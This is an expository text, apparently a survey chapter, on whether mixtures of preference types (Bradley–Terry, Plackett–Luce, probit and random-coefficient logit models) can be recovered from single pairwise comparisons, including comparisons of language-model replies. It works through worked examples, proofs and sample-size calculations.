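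This example doesn't need a tied table either, because raising film A's scores by the same amount for everyone in both populations keeps the gaps equal and makes A the overall winner. It also works for longer lists if three genres of films replace the three films. With seven or more items, the count for three types is satisfied, but the mixture still can't be recovered. Because these mixtures are specially chosen, they don't settle whether typical mixtures of three types can be recovered. Fang and colleagues describe the result for two types as filling a long-standing gap and say that many others remain open.

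### Examples that survive longer answers

Some populations remain indistinguishable even if people rank several items. Oh and Shah give an example with four items, in which two populations agree on all pairs and all rankings of three items. Each population has two equally large types, and each type always gives the same ranking. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, apply the same kind of example to language model replies, using the populations from Fishburn's example. One population combines the rankings ABCD and BADC, and the other combines ABDC and BACD.

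A fixed ranking is the limit of a Bradley–Terry type as the gaps between scores grow without bound, and no finite scores produce it exactly. The two tables are therefore equal only in the limit. Suppose that every type has a score gap of 1 between A and B and between C and D, and that the average score of A and B is 5 above that of C and D. Then A beats C with probability 0.993 in the population modelled on ABCD and BADC, and with probability 0.990 in the one modelled on ABDC and BACD. With finite scores, the example shows that two very different populations can have nearly the same table. Two types on four items have seven free parameters, but the table has only six pair probabilities, so exact matches exist for typical finite scores, though not between these two populations.

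Ammar, Oh and colleagues (2014), in *What's Your Choice?*, extend the limiting example to larger sets of items. For every whole number i, they construct two mixtures of 2ⁱ types over 2ⁱ⁺¹ items, with the same weights, that cannot be told apart when each person ranks 2i + 1 items.

| Items | Types | Length of ranking that still fails |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 16 | 8 | 7 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 19 |

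A single comparison is a ranking of length 2, so it is too short in every row. The construction adds little for single comparisons, because the count already rules out identifying mixtures with half as many types as items. But it shows that much longer rankings can also be too short, and that the length required grows with the logarithm of the number of items. The construction needs the number of types to grow with the number of items. For a fixed number of types, Ammar and colleagues prove that rankings whose length grows logarithmically with the number of items are enough to group people correctly with high probability, if each type's strengths are well separated and the types' rankings are random.

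Li and colleagues state a related limit for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. In this model, a person picks a top item with probability proportional to its strength, then picks again in the same way from the remaining items. Adapting a 2016 result by Zhao and colleagues, they show that when people rank at most 2k − 1 items, some distinct mixtures of k types produce the same distribution of rankings. This limit applies to rankings of up to three items for two types and up to five items for three types.

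One experiment tested this with a small language model trained on artificial rankings, in which each reply had a separate score for each type. The experiment varied the number of types from two to four and the length of the rankings from two to eight replies, and measured how often the model assigned a ranking to the right type. With single comparisons and three or four types, the model did no better than chance.

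This fits the theory, but one binary answer reveals little about a person's type even when the types are known exactly. In the original film population, with its 60–40 split between types, someone who compares B with C most probably belongs to the larger type whichever film they choose. So the best guess is always the larger type, which is right 60 per cent of the time with or without the answer. Poor classification of individuals therefore doesn't prove that the mixture can't be recovered.

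Li and colleagues' limit guarantees only that some different mixtures give the same pair probabilities. It applies to mixtures of two types observed through single comparisons, for any number of items, even though a typical mixture is recoverable in principle when there are five or more items.

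## Two types and five or more items: when recovery is possible in principle

The mixtures in the last section that shared a pair table were either specially constructed or involved fewer than five items. For two types and five or more items, Zhang and colleagues proved that the pair table determines every mixture except those in a set of measure zero.

With four items and unknown weights, recovery is impossible because there are more unknowns than equations. If the investigator already knows the weights, four items give six equations for six unknowns, but Zhang and colleagues' proof still requires five items, because a system with as many equations as unknowns can have several separate solutions.

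The population at the centre of the proof is recoverable. Type 1 makes up 30 per cent of people and gives items 1 to 5 strengths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Type 2 makes up the other 70 per cent and gives them strengths of 1, 8, 9, 3 and 2.

| Pair | Type 1 (weight 0.3) | Type 2 (weight 0.7) | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.178 |
| 1 over 3 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.145 |
| 1 over 4 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.235 |
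| 1 over 5 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.283 |
| 2 over 3 | 0.400 | 0.471 | 0.449 |
| 2 over 4 | 0.333 | 0.727 | 0.609 |
| 2 over 5 | 0.286 | 0.800 | 0.646 |
| 3 over 4 | 0.429 | 0.750 | 0.654 |
| 3 over 5 | 0.375 | 0.818 | 0.685 |
| 4 over 5 | 0.444 | 0.600 | 0.553 |

An investigator who knew the last column exactly and knew there were two types could work out the other two columns and the weights, because no other pair of Bradley–Terry types produces these ten numbers.

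### The proof

Earlier proofs for similar models reduced the problem to linear algebra by using richer data, such as choices among three items or several answers from the same person. Single comparisons don't allow this, so Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry, the study of the solutions of polynomial equations.

Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the unknown strengths that the two types give item i, with x₁ = y₁ = 1 by convention, and let w be the unknown weight of the first type. Each pair probability gives one equation:

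w xᵢ/(xᵢ + xⱼ) + (1 − w) yᵢ/(yᵢ + yⱼ) = pᵢⱼ.

Multiplying by both denominators and collecting terms turns this into a polynomial equation:

(1 − pᵢⱼ)xᵢyᵢ + (w − pᵢⱼ)xᵢyⱼ + (1 − w − pᵢⱼ)xⱼyᵢ − pᵢⱼxⱼyⱼ = 0.

Five items give ten such equations in nine unknowns. The multiplication can introduce false solutions in which a denominator is zero. Zhang and colleagues exclude these by adding equations such as t(x₂ + x₃) = 1, which no value of t can satisfy if x₂ + x₃ is zero.

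Any table that comes from two distinct types gives at least two solutions, the true one and the same one with the types relabelled. To show that there are usually no others, Zhang and colleagues count the solutions for one population and then extend the result to almost all populations.

The extension uses the fact that, in a family of polynomial equations, the number of solutions is at its minimum for almost all parameter values and rises only on an exceptional set. For example, the equation tx = 0 has only the solution x = 0 unless t = 0, when every x is a solution. If every typical population has at least two solutions and a single test population has exactly two, then two is the typical number. Polynomial equations define the exceptional set, so it has measure zero.

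The test population has to be chosen carefully, because solutions can disappear to infinity. For example, (1 − tx)x = 0 has two solutions, 0 and 1/t, unless t = 0, when only the first remains. Someone who tested only t = 0 would wrongly conclude that one solution is typical. Zhang and colleagues check for this by using Magma, a computer algebra program, to rewrite the equations in a standard form called a Gröbner basis. If none of the coefficients in this form is zero for the test population, no solution has disappeared to infinity. The population in the table above passes this check, and Magma finds exactly two solutions for it. This count includes complex solutions, so it covers every solution with positive real strengths.

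The last step extends the result from five items to any larger number. Suppose the investigator already knows the weight and both types' strengths for the first n − 1 items. Item n adds two unknowns, xₙ and yₙ, and its comparison with each earlier item gives one equation. The only nonlinear term in each equation is a multiple of xₙyₙ. She can use the equation for item 1 to eliminate this term from the equations for items 2 and 3. That leaves two linear equations in two unknowns, which have a single solution except on another set of measure zero.

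This argument uses the ten comparisons among the first five items and only three for each item added after that. For a typical mixture over 100 items, exact probabilities for 295 well-chosen pairs out of 4,950 would therefore be enough.

Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a method with a reasonable amount of data and computing time could find the types.

### What the exceptional set contains

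The theorem is compatible with Chidambaram and colleagues' lemma, because the equal camps with opposite scores in their proof belong to the set of measure zero. With five items, such camps have four free parameters instead of nine, because the camps are the same size and the first camp's scores determine the second's.

Fang and colleagues contrast the theorem with another negative result, Zhao and Xia's 2019 counterexample showing that mixtures of Bradley–Terry types are not strictly identifiable.

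The theorem doesn't automatically cover the model in Chidambaram and colleagues' paper, where a reply's score is a weighted sum of its features. With 100 replies and ten features, each type has only ten free weights instead of 99 free score gaps. The populations this model allows then lie in a set of measure zero in the space the theorem covers, so the theorem doesn't show whether typical ones among them are recoverable. They may well be, since there are fewer unknowns, but that would need a separate proof.

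Some of the exceptions that Zhang and colleagues would assume away are quite ordinary. Suppose 70 per cent of people have scores θ and 30 per cent have −θ. If Δ is the score gap between two items in the larger camp, the pair probability is

0.7σ(Δ) + 0.3(1 − σ(Δ)) = 0.3 + 0.4σ(Δ).

Suppose that 40 per cent of people have scores θ and the other 60 per cent are indifferent among all the items. The pair probability is then 0.4σ(Δ) + 0.6 × ½, the same as for the 70–30 split. Both populations consist of two Bradley–Terry types, and their tables match for any number of items. The 70–30 split is therefore in the exceptional set even though its camps are unequal in size.

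The same calculation works for other proportions. If 10 per cent of people click at random and the rest share one set of scores, the table is the same as if 5 per cent had exactly the opposite preferences and nobody clicked at random. The first population is realistic, since Saravanan and colleagues point out that some people choose only because the form requires it. An investigator who assumes away the exceptional set is assuming that the population is not a single type plus a group of random clickers.

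Whether a set has measure zero also depends on the range of populations considered. Populations with two types of exactly equal size have measure zero among all two-type mixtures, so the theorem would be true even if none of them were recoverable. An investigator who knew her two groups were equal in size would need a separate result. Zhang and colleagues showed that when the weights are known to be 0.7 and 0.3, typical scores are recoverable from five or more items, and they say the same procedure can check other weights.

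Populations close to an exceptional one can also be very hard to recover. If the smaller camp in the 70–30 split scores one film 0.1 higher than exact opposition would require, the population may leave the exceptional set. But the probabilities for that film change by at most 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.0075, because the logistic curve's slope never exceeds 0.25, and the other probabilities stay the same. The investigator would therefore need to detect a difference of at most 0.75 percentage points to tell this table from the one produced when 40 per cent have scores θ and 60 per cent are indifferent. On one pair, it takes about 40,000 answers for a difference of 0.75 points to be three times its standard error. Small adjustments to the second population's scores could bring the two tables even closer.

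### Three or more types

There seems to be no comparable theorem for three or more types. Zhang and colleagues say their method could in principle handle more types, but they apply it only to two. Fang and colleagues' September 2026 survey gives no result for single comparisons beyond that of Zhang and colleagues.

More is known when each person ranks all n items. According to the same survey, Zhao and colleagues proved in 2016 that typical mixtures of up to ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋! Plackett–Luce types are then recoverable if n is at least six. For ten items, that is 4!, or 24 types.

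For pair tables, the evidence on more than two types comes from simulations. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted mixtures of up to five types to comparisons among 50 items, made by people and by seven language models. Each type in their model also has a guessing rate, the probability that it ignores its scores and picks at random. With five types, the model has 254 unknowns, far fewer than the 1,225 pair probabilities. Because they thought the model might well be unidentifiable, they generated artificial data from known mixtures and checked whether their method could find them. The method recovered mixtures of up to four types well but did worse with five.

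This is encouraging for up to four types, but it doesn't prove that the solutions are unique. The method's prior assumptions favour a small number of types, and this can lead it to return one of several populations that fit equally well. The poorer results with five types might be due to a lack of identifiability, or just to too little data or a difficult search.

The guessing rate adds another ambiguity, because a single type that guesses 60 per cent of the time has the same pair probabilities as the 70–30 split, 0.3 + 0.4σ(Δ). The model therefore allows at least three explanations of that table: opposed camps, one type alongside a group of indifferent people, and one type that often guesses.

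This matters for one of the paper's main findings, which comes from the Moral Machine experiment, where people were asked whom a runaway car should sacrifice. Chawla and colleagues found a type with 59 per cent of the weight that protects children and pregnant women, a second with 26 per cent that reverses this preference and protects people of high status, and a third with the remaining 15 per cent. If the first two were exact opposites and guessed equally often, the same pair probabilities would come from 33 per cent with the first type's preferences, 52 per cent who chose at random and the same third type. The fitted types need not be exact opposites, so the data may contain some evidence for the second type. But a good fit to the pair probabilities doesn't show how much of its estimated 26 per cent depends on the form of the model.

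### How many answers it takes to see that there is more than one type

An investigator who cannot recover the types may still want to know whether a single type could explain her table. Suppose 70 per cent of people give films C, B and A scores of 0, 1 and 2, and 30 per cent give them the opposite scores. Since σ(1) = 0.7311 and σ(2) = 0.8808, the pair probabilities are:

- A over B, and B over C: 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7311 = 0.592
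- A over C: 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8808 = 0.652

If everyone belonged to one Bradley–Terry type, the odds for A over C would be the odds for A over B times the odds for B over C. Both of those are 0.5924/0.4076, or 1.4535, so the odds for A over C would be 1.4535², or 2.113. That is a probability of 2.113/3.113, or 0.679. The true probability is 0.0264 lower.

If N people compare A with C, the standard error of the observed share is √(0.6523 × 0.3477/N), or 0.476/√N. For 0.0264 to be three standard errors, √N must be 3 × 0.476/0.0264, or about 54, so N is about 2,900.

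This calculation treats the prediction of 0.679 as exact, but the investigator would estimate it from the other two pairs, whose shares also have sampling errors. Allowing for these, she needs about 8,000 answers on each of the three pairs. The table gives both results for other score gaps between neighbouring films.

| Gap between neighbours | A over B and B over C | A over C | A over C if there were one type | Answers on A–C, prediction exact | Answers on each pair, all three estimated |
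|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.652 | 0.693 | 0.779 | 260 | 580 |
| 1 | 0.592 | 0.652 | 0.679 | 2,900 | 8,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.549 | 0.592 | 0.597 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.5490 | 0.5496 | 5.5 million | 16.5 million |

Halving the gap from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the number of answers by about 35, and halving it again multiplies it by about 54. For small gaps, the difference between the true probability and the prediction is approximately

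c(1 − c²)g³/8,

where g is the gap and c is 2w − 1, or 0.4 here. Halving g divides the difference by eight. The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so it eventually rises by a factor of 64 each time. The factor c(1 − c²) is zero when c is 0 or 1, which means that the difference also disappears if the camps are equally large or if everyone agrees.

Even after finding the difference, the investigator would know only that a single Bradley–Terry type doesn't fit the data. She still couldn't tell whether the population consisted of the opposed camps or of 40 per cent with the larger camp's scores and 60 per cent with no preference.

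### The logistic curve and the number of types

The theorem assumes that people of each type choose exactly according to the logistic curve σ. The curve's shape provides all the information that makes recovery possible. Suppose that each type instead followed a straight line, choosing i over j with probability ½ + s(θᵢ − θⱼ), where s is a constant small enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1. The average over types would be

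½ + s(θ̄ᵢ − θ̄ⱼ),

where θ̄ᵢ is the weighted average of the types' scores for item i. This is exactly the table of a single type with the average scores. Under the straight-line model, an investigator could therefore never detect a second type, with any number of items or answers.

Because the logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, weak preferences give little evidence of whether there are two types or one. That evidence comes from the way the curve bends, so an investigator who assumes a curve with the wrong bend can find types that don't exist.

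The main alternative to the logistic curve is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose everyone belongs to one type that follows the normal curve, and A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.731. A then beats C with probability 0.891, compared with 0.881 for a single logistic type. With about 8,300 answers comparing A and C, this difference would be three standard errors if the logistic prediction were exact.

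The population has one type, but an investigator who assumed the logistic curve would conclude that it was mixed, and she could find two types that fit. In one such fit, half the people have a score gap of 1.52 between A and B and 0.58 between B and C, and the other half have the same gaps in reverse order. This mixture reproduces all three probabilities to three decimal places.

With three films, two types have so many free parameters that finding a fit is often easy. With more items, two logistic types will not usually match a normal-curve table exactly. Enough data would expose the error, but with a moderate sample they may fit well enough to hide it. Fang and colleagues mention recent work by Song and colleagues that leaves the curve unspecified. That avoids assuming the wrong curve but weakens the evidence for types. For example, 0.3 + 0.4σ(Δ) is a smooth, rising and symmetric curve,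 so a single type that follows it explains the whole table of the 70–30 population.

The theorem also assumes that the investigator knows there are exactly two types. Fang and colleagues describe a standard way to derive the Bradley–Terry model, which adds independent Gumbel noise to each item's score and chooses the item with the higher total. Adding noise to all five items' scores at once produces a complete ranking. If each person drew one such ranking and kept it permanently, the population would have the same pair table as the original type.

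A Bradley–Terry type with very large score gaps behaves almost like a fixed ranking. A mixture of up to 120 such types, one for each ranking of the five items, can therefore match the pair table of any two-type population as closely as we like. This includes the table at the start of this section, so its two types are uniquely determined only if we rule out larger numbers of types in advance.

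## Tastes that vary continuously across people

The theorem for two types doesn't help if tastes don't fall into a small number of kinds, and people's liking for long answers or horror films probably varies by degrees. Chidambaram and colleagues divide people into types in their method, but say that real preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum. What an investigator can learn about such a spectrum from single comparisons depends on whether they have only a list of items or also know how the items differ.

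### Normally distributed utilities

The correlated probit model can be defined for any list of items. Each person has a number Xᵢ, called a utility, for every item i, and picks whichever of two items has the higher utility. Across people, the utilities follow a joint normal distribution with means μ and covariance matrix Σ. The mean μᵢ is the average liking for item i, and Σᵢⱼ is positive if people who like i more than average also tend to like j more than average.

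The difference Xᵢ − Xⱼ is then also normal. Its mean is μᵢ − μⱼ, and its variance is sᵢⱼ² = Σᵢᵢ + Σⱼⱼ − 2Σᵢⱼ. The pair probability is therefore

P(i beats j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / sᵢⱼ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and sᵢⱼ is the standard deviation of the difference. If sᵢⱼ is the same for every pair, this is the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

Each entry in the pair table gives only the ratio of a mean difference to its standard deviation. If the average gap between two films doubles and people's opinions of that gap also vary twice as much, the share who prefer the first film stays the same. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that this ambiguity affects every correlated probit population with three or more items, so infinitely many combinations of μ and Σ produce the same table. These combinations describe different populations, because they differ by more than a shift or rescaling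 of all the utilities, which would change no one's choices.

The simplest case is μ = 0, when every ratio is zero and every pair probability is one half, whatever the covariances.

If only two items have equal means, the same argument applies to that pair, because changing their covariance changes no other sᵢⱼ and their pair probability stays at one half. If all the means are different, the proof works by shifting them slightly and rescaling each sᵢⱼ to keep every ratio the same. A small enough shift always leaves a valid covariance matrix.

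The two populations of film viewers below show how much this can matter.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean utilities of A, B and C | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1.4, 0 |
| Standard deviation of A − B | 2 | 1.2 |
| Standard deviation of B − C | 2 | 2.8 |
| Standard deviation of A − C | 2 | 2 |
| Prefer A to B | 69% | 69% |
| Prefer B to C | 69% | 69% |
| Prefer A to C | 84% | 84% |
| Like A best | 63% | 55% |
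| Like B best | 27% | 30% |
| Like C best | 10% | 15% |

In population 1, the three utilities are independent. A viewer who picks A over B probably likes A a lot, so the chance that they also prefer A to C rises from 84 to 91 per cent. In population 2, the same choice lowers that chance from 84 to 79 per cent. A service could not tell from the pair table whether a viewer's first answer should raise or lower its estimate for the next.

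Adding items doesn't remove the ambiguity here, although it can with two Bradley–Terry types. Suppose the investigator sets one item's mean to 0 and uses the gap between it and a second item's mean as her unit. The means of the other n − 2 items are still free. If all the means differ, their values and the table together determine every sᵢⱼ, and some range of values always gives a valid covariance matrix. With 100 items, the table leaves 98 means undetermined.

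The table still restricts the covariances, because it determines them once the means are chosen. Experiments by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show both this restriction and its limits. The researchers simulated people with correlated utilities and tested how well several models predicted a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others. When all the means were zero and the covariances were plus or minus one, a probit model trained on single comparisons was right 50 per cent of the time, while a method that used each person's ratings was right 78 per cent of the time. When the means varied, both were right about 95 per cent of the time.

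Fitting correlations to single comparisons can also make predictions worse. In the simulations with uncorrelated utilities, the probit model estimated correlations that didn't exist. In all 16 tests on real ratings and rankings of films, jokes and sushi, it was one to five percentage points less accurate than the simple logit model, which assumes no correlations.

### Items with known features

The random-coefficient logit model, the setting of Chidambaram and colleagues' lemma, uses more information about the items because each person scores an item by applying their own weights to its known features.

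Each film added to a list adds an unknown for every person, which is how much they like it. A new reply with known features adds no unknowns, because each person's score for it depends on the same weights as their scores for all the other replies. The investigator can therefore vary the difference in features between two replies and see how the share of people who choose the first one changes.

Suppose replies differ in length, measured in hundreds of words, and in accuracy, measured on a numerical scale. Everyone gives accuracy a weight of 1. The table shows the share of people who choose the longer reply in three populations that differ in their weights on length.

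| Extra length | Accuracy advantage of the shorter reply | Everyone has weight 1 | Half have weight 3.23, half 0 | 75% have weight 3.23, 25% have −3.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 62% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 3 | 12% | 30% | 42% |

If the investigator compared only equally accurate replies that differ by 100 words, she would get the first row and could not distinguish the populations. By varying the difference in length, she can tell the first population from the other two, because almost everyone in it chooses the longer reply when the difference is large enough, whereas in the others the share never rises above 75 per cent.

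Varying only the length cannot distinguish the second population from the third. As in the earlier 70–30 split, opposed camps give the same shares as one smaller camp mixed with people who have no preference.

Making the shorter reply more accurate does separate them. People who dislike length already choose the shorter reply, so its extra accuracy hardly changes their choices, but it persuades many people who don't care about length. Because everyone prefers more accurate replies, the investigator can use accuracy to measure how strongly people feel about length.

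### When single choices identify the weights

Economists have worked out general conditions for this kind of recovery. Gautier and Kitamura (2009), in *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*, study a model that doesn't assume the logistic curve. A person chooses the first of two options if

β₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d ≥ 0,

where the x's are the differences between the options' features and the β's vary from person to person. The first number, β₁, has no feature attached and includes any noise in the choice. Multiplying all of a person's β's by the same positive number changes nothing, so only the direction of the vector β matters. One can therefore picture each person as a point on a sphere.

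Suppose people choose between a Rioja and a Bordeaux, and the investigator varies a single feature, how much cheaper the Rioja is. If everyone prefers to pay less, each person has a smallest discount at which they would switch to the Rioja. If 30 per cent choose it when the prices are equal and 45 per cent when it is £2 cheaper, then 15 per cent of people switch at a discount between £0 and £2. As with Lin's lotteries, varying the discount across people gives the whole distribution of these switching points.

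Suppose that some buyers take a low price as a sign of bad wine, and give up the Rioja when its discount becomes too large. The rise of 15 percentage points could come from 15 per cent switching to the Rioja and nobody leaving it, or from 20 per cent switching to it and 5 per cent leaving it. The data show only the difference between the two percentages. In general, if f(b) is the density of people with weights b, single choices depend on f only through f(b) − f(−b), so they cannot determine f without a further assumption about how f(b) and f(−b) are related.

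*Maximum likelihood estimation of a binary choice model with random coefficients* (Ichimura and Thompson, 1998) shows that the distribution of weights is identifiable if everyone's weights lie in the same half of the sphere. This holds if at least one weight has the same sign for everyone, as when all buyers prefer to pay less. The investigator doesn't need to know in advance which half.

*Adaptive estimation in the nonparametric random coefficients binary choice model* (Gautier and Le Pennec, 2011) uses a weaker condition, f(b) × f(−b) = 0, meaning that no taste occurs in the population together with its exact opposite. At most one of the two densities is then above zero, so the sign of f(b) − f(−b) shows which taste is present and its size shows how common it is. In the wine example, if the Rioja's share rose, nobody would have switched away from it. The half-sphere condition is stronger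 because it implies that people are unanimous about some difference between the options, or come arbitrarily close to unanimity as the difference grows.

Whichever condition the investigator uses, people's weights must also be unrelated to the options they see, which random assignment achieves, and the feature differences must vary from minus infinity to plus infinity in every combination. Gautier and Kitamura point out that the second requirement rules out features that are bounded or take only a few values. If the Rioja is never more than £5 cheaper, for example, the investigator learns nothing about how tastes vary among people who would need a larger discount to choose it.

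The half-sphere condition has testable consequences. If everyone prefers to pay less, the Rioja's share should rise from 0 to 100 per cent as its price falls from extremely high to extremely low. If the share rises only from 10 to 90 per cent, at least 10 per cent of people respond to price in the opposite way. An investigator has to offer those extreme prices to find this out.

One of Gautier and Kitamura's simulations shows how much a shared taste helps. They drew half of the simulated people from around weights of 0.7 and −0.7 and the other half from around −0.7 and 0.7, but gave everyone a third weight of exactly 1. An estimate from 500 choices located both groups roughly correctly. Without the third weight, the groups would have been opposites, and single choices would have revealed nothing about them.

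### Slow convergence

Even when the distribution of weights is identifiable, estimating it takes far more data than estimating a pair probability. In the wine example, the density of switching points is the slope of the Rioja's share plotted against its discount. To estimate the slope, the investigator has to divide the difference between two observed shares by the difference in price.

Suppose she asks 1,000 people about each of two discounts that are £1 apart, and about half choose the Rioja each time. The standard error of the slope is then about 2.2 percentage points per pound, compared with a true slope of 7.5 in the example above. For finer detail, she could use discounts 50p apart, but the standard error would double, and she would need four times as many answers to bring it back down. If she uses widely spaced discounts instead, she can't distinguish between people whose switching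 points lie between the same two discounts.

Each additional feature makes this worse. Gautier and Kitamura show that recovering the distribution of d weights is like taking d/2 derivatives of the choice shares. Under favourable conditions, the error of their estimate shrinks in proportion to N^(−s/(2s + 2d − 1)), where N is the number of answers and s measures how smooth the distribution is. The error of an ordinary share shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many answers. For s = 2, which roughly means that the density has two derivatives, the formula gives these figures:

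| Features | Weights (d), including β₁ | Factor by which answers must grow to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 2 | 3 | 23 |
| 4 | 5 | 91 |
| 9 | 10 | 2,900 |
| 20 | 21 | 5.9 million |

Gautier and Le Pennec prove that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors for all distributions of a given smoothness.

Researchers often avoid the problem by assuming that the weights follow a distribution of known shape, such as the normal. They then need to estimate only its mean and covariance, which takes far fewer answers, but the result depends on the assumption. A normal distribution has one peak, so it cannot represent two separate groups. If its mean is zero, each option in every pair is chosen with probability one half, as in the probit model.

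### Replies from a language model

Random assignment is the easiest of these conditions to meet when people compare replies from a language model, because an investigator can choose the prompts and replies and assign them at random. If people write their own prompts, those who ask for poems may care more about style than those who ask for tax advice, which would make weights and features related.

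The half-sphere condition is plausible in some settings. For factual questions, nearly everyone probably prefers the more accurate of two otherwise identical replies, if they can tell which one it is. For jokes, political essays or advice, it's harder to name a feature that everyone values in the same direction.

People who click at random violate the condition even when everyone else agrees. They have zero weight on every feature, so β₁ alone determines their choices. β₁ is positive about half the time and negative otherwise, which puts these people at two opposite points on the sphere.

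The condition on features is the least realistic, because whether a reply contains a refusal is a yes-or-no feature, and a reply cannot have fewer than zero words. Gautier and Kitamura's simplest convergence result requires feature differences with tails so heavy that they have no finite average, and the rate they can guarantee gets slower as the tails get thinner. Their method for including yes-or-no features assumes that each of those features, and at least one wide-ranging feature, has the same weight for everyone. An investigator who used it for refusals would be assuming that everyone minds them equally.

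The number of features is also an obstacle. Chidambaram and colleagues expect a realistic description of replies to need very many features, and the table above shows how much even 20 would require. Their positive result, which they take from Fox and colleagues (2012), requires only that features vary in a region around zero, but it applies to choices among three or more replies.

An experiment with one or two features, plus a wide-ranging feature that everyone values, might meet the conditions for identification closely enough to be useful. Ordinary replies that are each compared only once fall far short of those conditions.

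## Why disagreement between people looks like noise within a person

Even when single answers show how tastes are distributed, they can't show whether the tastes belong to different people or to the same people at different moments. Someone who chose A might choose A every time, or might choose B tomorrow. An investigator could find out by asking again, but in this design each person answers only once.

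### One pair with a 60–40 split

Suppose 60 per cent of the people who compare A with B choose A. Let p be the chance that a particular person would choose A on a given occasion. Someone with a firm preference has a p of 0 or 1, and someone who wavers has a p in between. If each person answers only once, the answers fix the average of p at 0.6 but contain no other information about p, so every population with that average produces the same data.

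| Population | Variance of p across people | Chance that a person would give the same answer again |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.6 | 0 | 52% |
| Half choose A with probability 0.8, half with probability 0.4 | 0.04 | 60% |
| 80% choose A with probability 0.75, 20% never choose it | 0.09 | 70% |
| 60% always choose A, 40% never choose it | 0.24 | 100% |

In every row, two strangers give the same answer 52 per cent of the time, because both choose A with probability 0.36 and both choose B with probability 0.16. In the first row, people agree with their own earlier answers no more often than they agree with strangers.

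If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as 0, the variance of the answers is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. This is the sum of the variance of p across people, which measures disagreement between them, and the average of p(1 − p), which measures noise within each person. One answer per person determines the total but not how it divides between the two, which ranges from all noise in the first row to all disagreement in the last.

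The variance of p cannot exceed 0.24. Since p lies between 0 and 1, p² is never larger than p, so the average of p² is at most the average of p, which is 0.6. The variance is the average of p² minus the square of the average of p, so it is at most 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24. It reaches 0.24 only if everyone's p is 0 or 1. Every value from 0 to 0.24 is possible, because if a share λ of people have firm preferences, split 60–40 in favor of A, and the rest choose A with probability 0.6 each time, the variance is 0.24λ.

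For a pair with probability P, the same argument gives a range from 0 to P(1 − P). The upper limit is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for a 90–10 split. A large majority leaves less variation to explain, but both extreme explanations remain possible. With a 90–10 split, one person in ten may always choose B, or everyone may choose B one time in ten.

### The same problem in employment figures

In labour economics, Ben-Porath (1973) raised this ambiguity when commenting on Jacob Mincer's model of women's employment in *Labor-force participation rates and the supply of labor*. Heckman and Willis (1975) retell Ben-Porath's example in *A Beta-Logistic Model for the Analysis of Sequential Labor Force Participation*.

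Suppose half of a group of married women work in any given year. One possibility is that each woman has a 50 per cent chance of working every year. She would then spend about half her married life in work, and a job would last two years on average. Another is that half the women always work and the other half never do. Nobody would then change status, and knowing whether a woman works this year would be enough to predict whether she works in any other year.

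The two cases have different economic consequences. If every woman moves in and out of work, she and her employer have less reason to invest in her training than a man and his employer have to invest in his, because she will have fewer years to use it. If half the women always work, those women have the same reason to train as men. A rise in the employment rate would strengthen every woman's incentive to train in the first case, but would only increase the number of women who have that incentive in the second.

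Heckman and Willis had two years of data on 1,583 married women, 41 per cent of whom worked in 1967. If every woman had had the same chance of working each year, independently of the year before, about 17 per cent would have worked in both years and 35 per cent in neither. The actual figures were 35 and 50 per cent. Of the women who worked in 1967, 86 per cent also worked in 1968, compared with 15 per cent of those who had not. The 1967 records alone would have been consistent with either of Ben-Porath's extremes.

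To describe these histories, Heckman and Willis assumed that p follows a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and can take many shapes between 0 and 1. They estimated a U-shaped distribution, in which most women had a p close to 0 or 1. With only one year of data, their model reduces to the ordinary logit model, which doesn't allow for differences of this kind. The chance that a randomly chosen person works is a/(a + b), so one year of data determines only the ratio of the two parameters. For example, a = 6 and b = 4 give an average p of 0.6 with most people fairly close to it, while a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 give the same average with most people near 0 or 1. The variance of p is 0.022 in the first case and 0.12 in the second.

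### Noisy people and people with fixed rankings

Even with data on every pair, an investigator may be unable to tell how much of a 60–40 split is noise. As the example with Gumbel noise showed, people with different fixed rankings can produce the same choice frequencies on every pair as identical, noisy Bradley–Terry people.

The match is one case of a general result about random utility models, in which a person gives each item a randomly drawn utility and picks the item with the highest. Under specified conditions, a random utility model can produce a set of choice probabilities if and only if some distribution over complete rankings can, according to the summary in *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* (2020). The result comes from Block and Marschak's *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959).

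If ties have probability zero, one draw of utilities puts all the items in order, and choosing the item with the highest utility from any set means choosing whichever comes first in that order. Every distribution of utilities therefore gives a distribution of rankings. Conversely, any distribution of rankings gives a distribution of utilities if we draw a ranking and assign its last item a utility of 1, the next-to-last a utility of 2, and so on.

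If each person answers only one question, the answers have the same distribution whether people draw a new ranking for every question or draw one ranking and keep it for life. In the first case, people are all alike and all noisy, while in the second they have firm preferences that differ from person to person. The distributions match because each person's answer uses only one draw.

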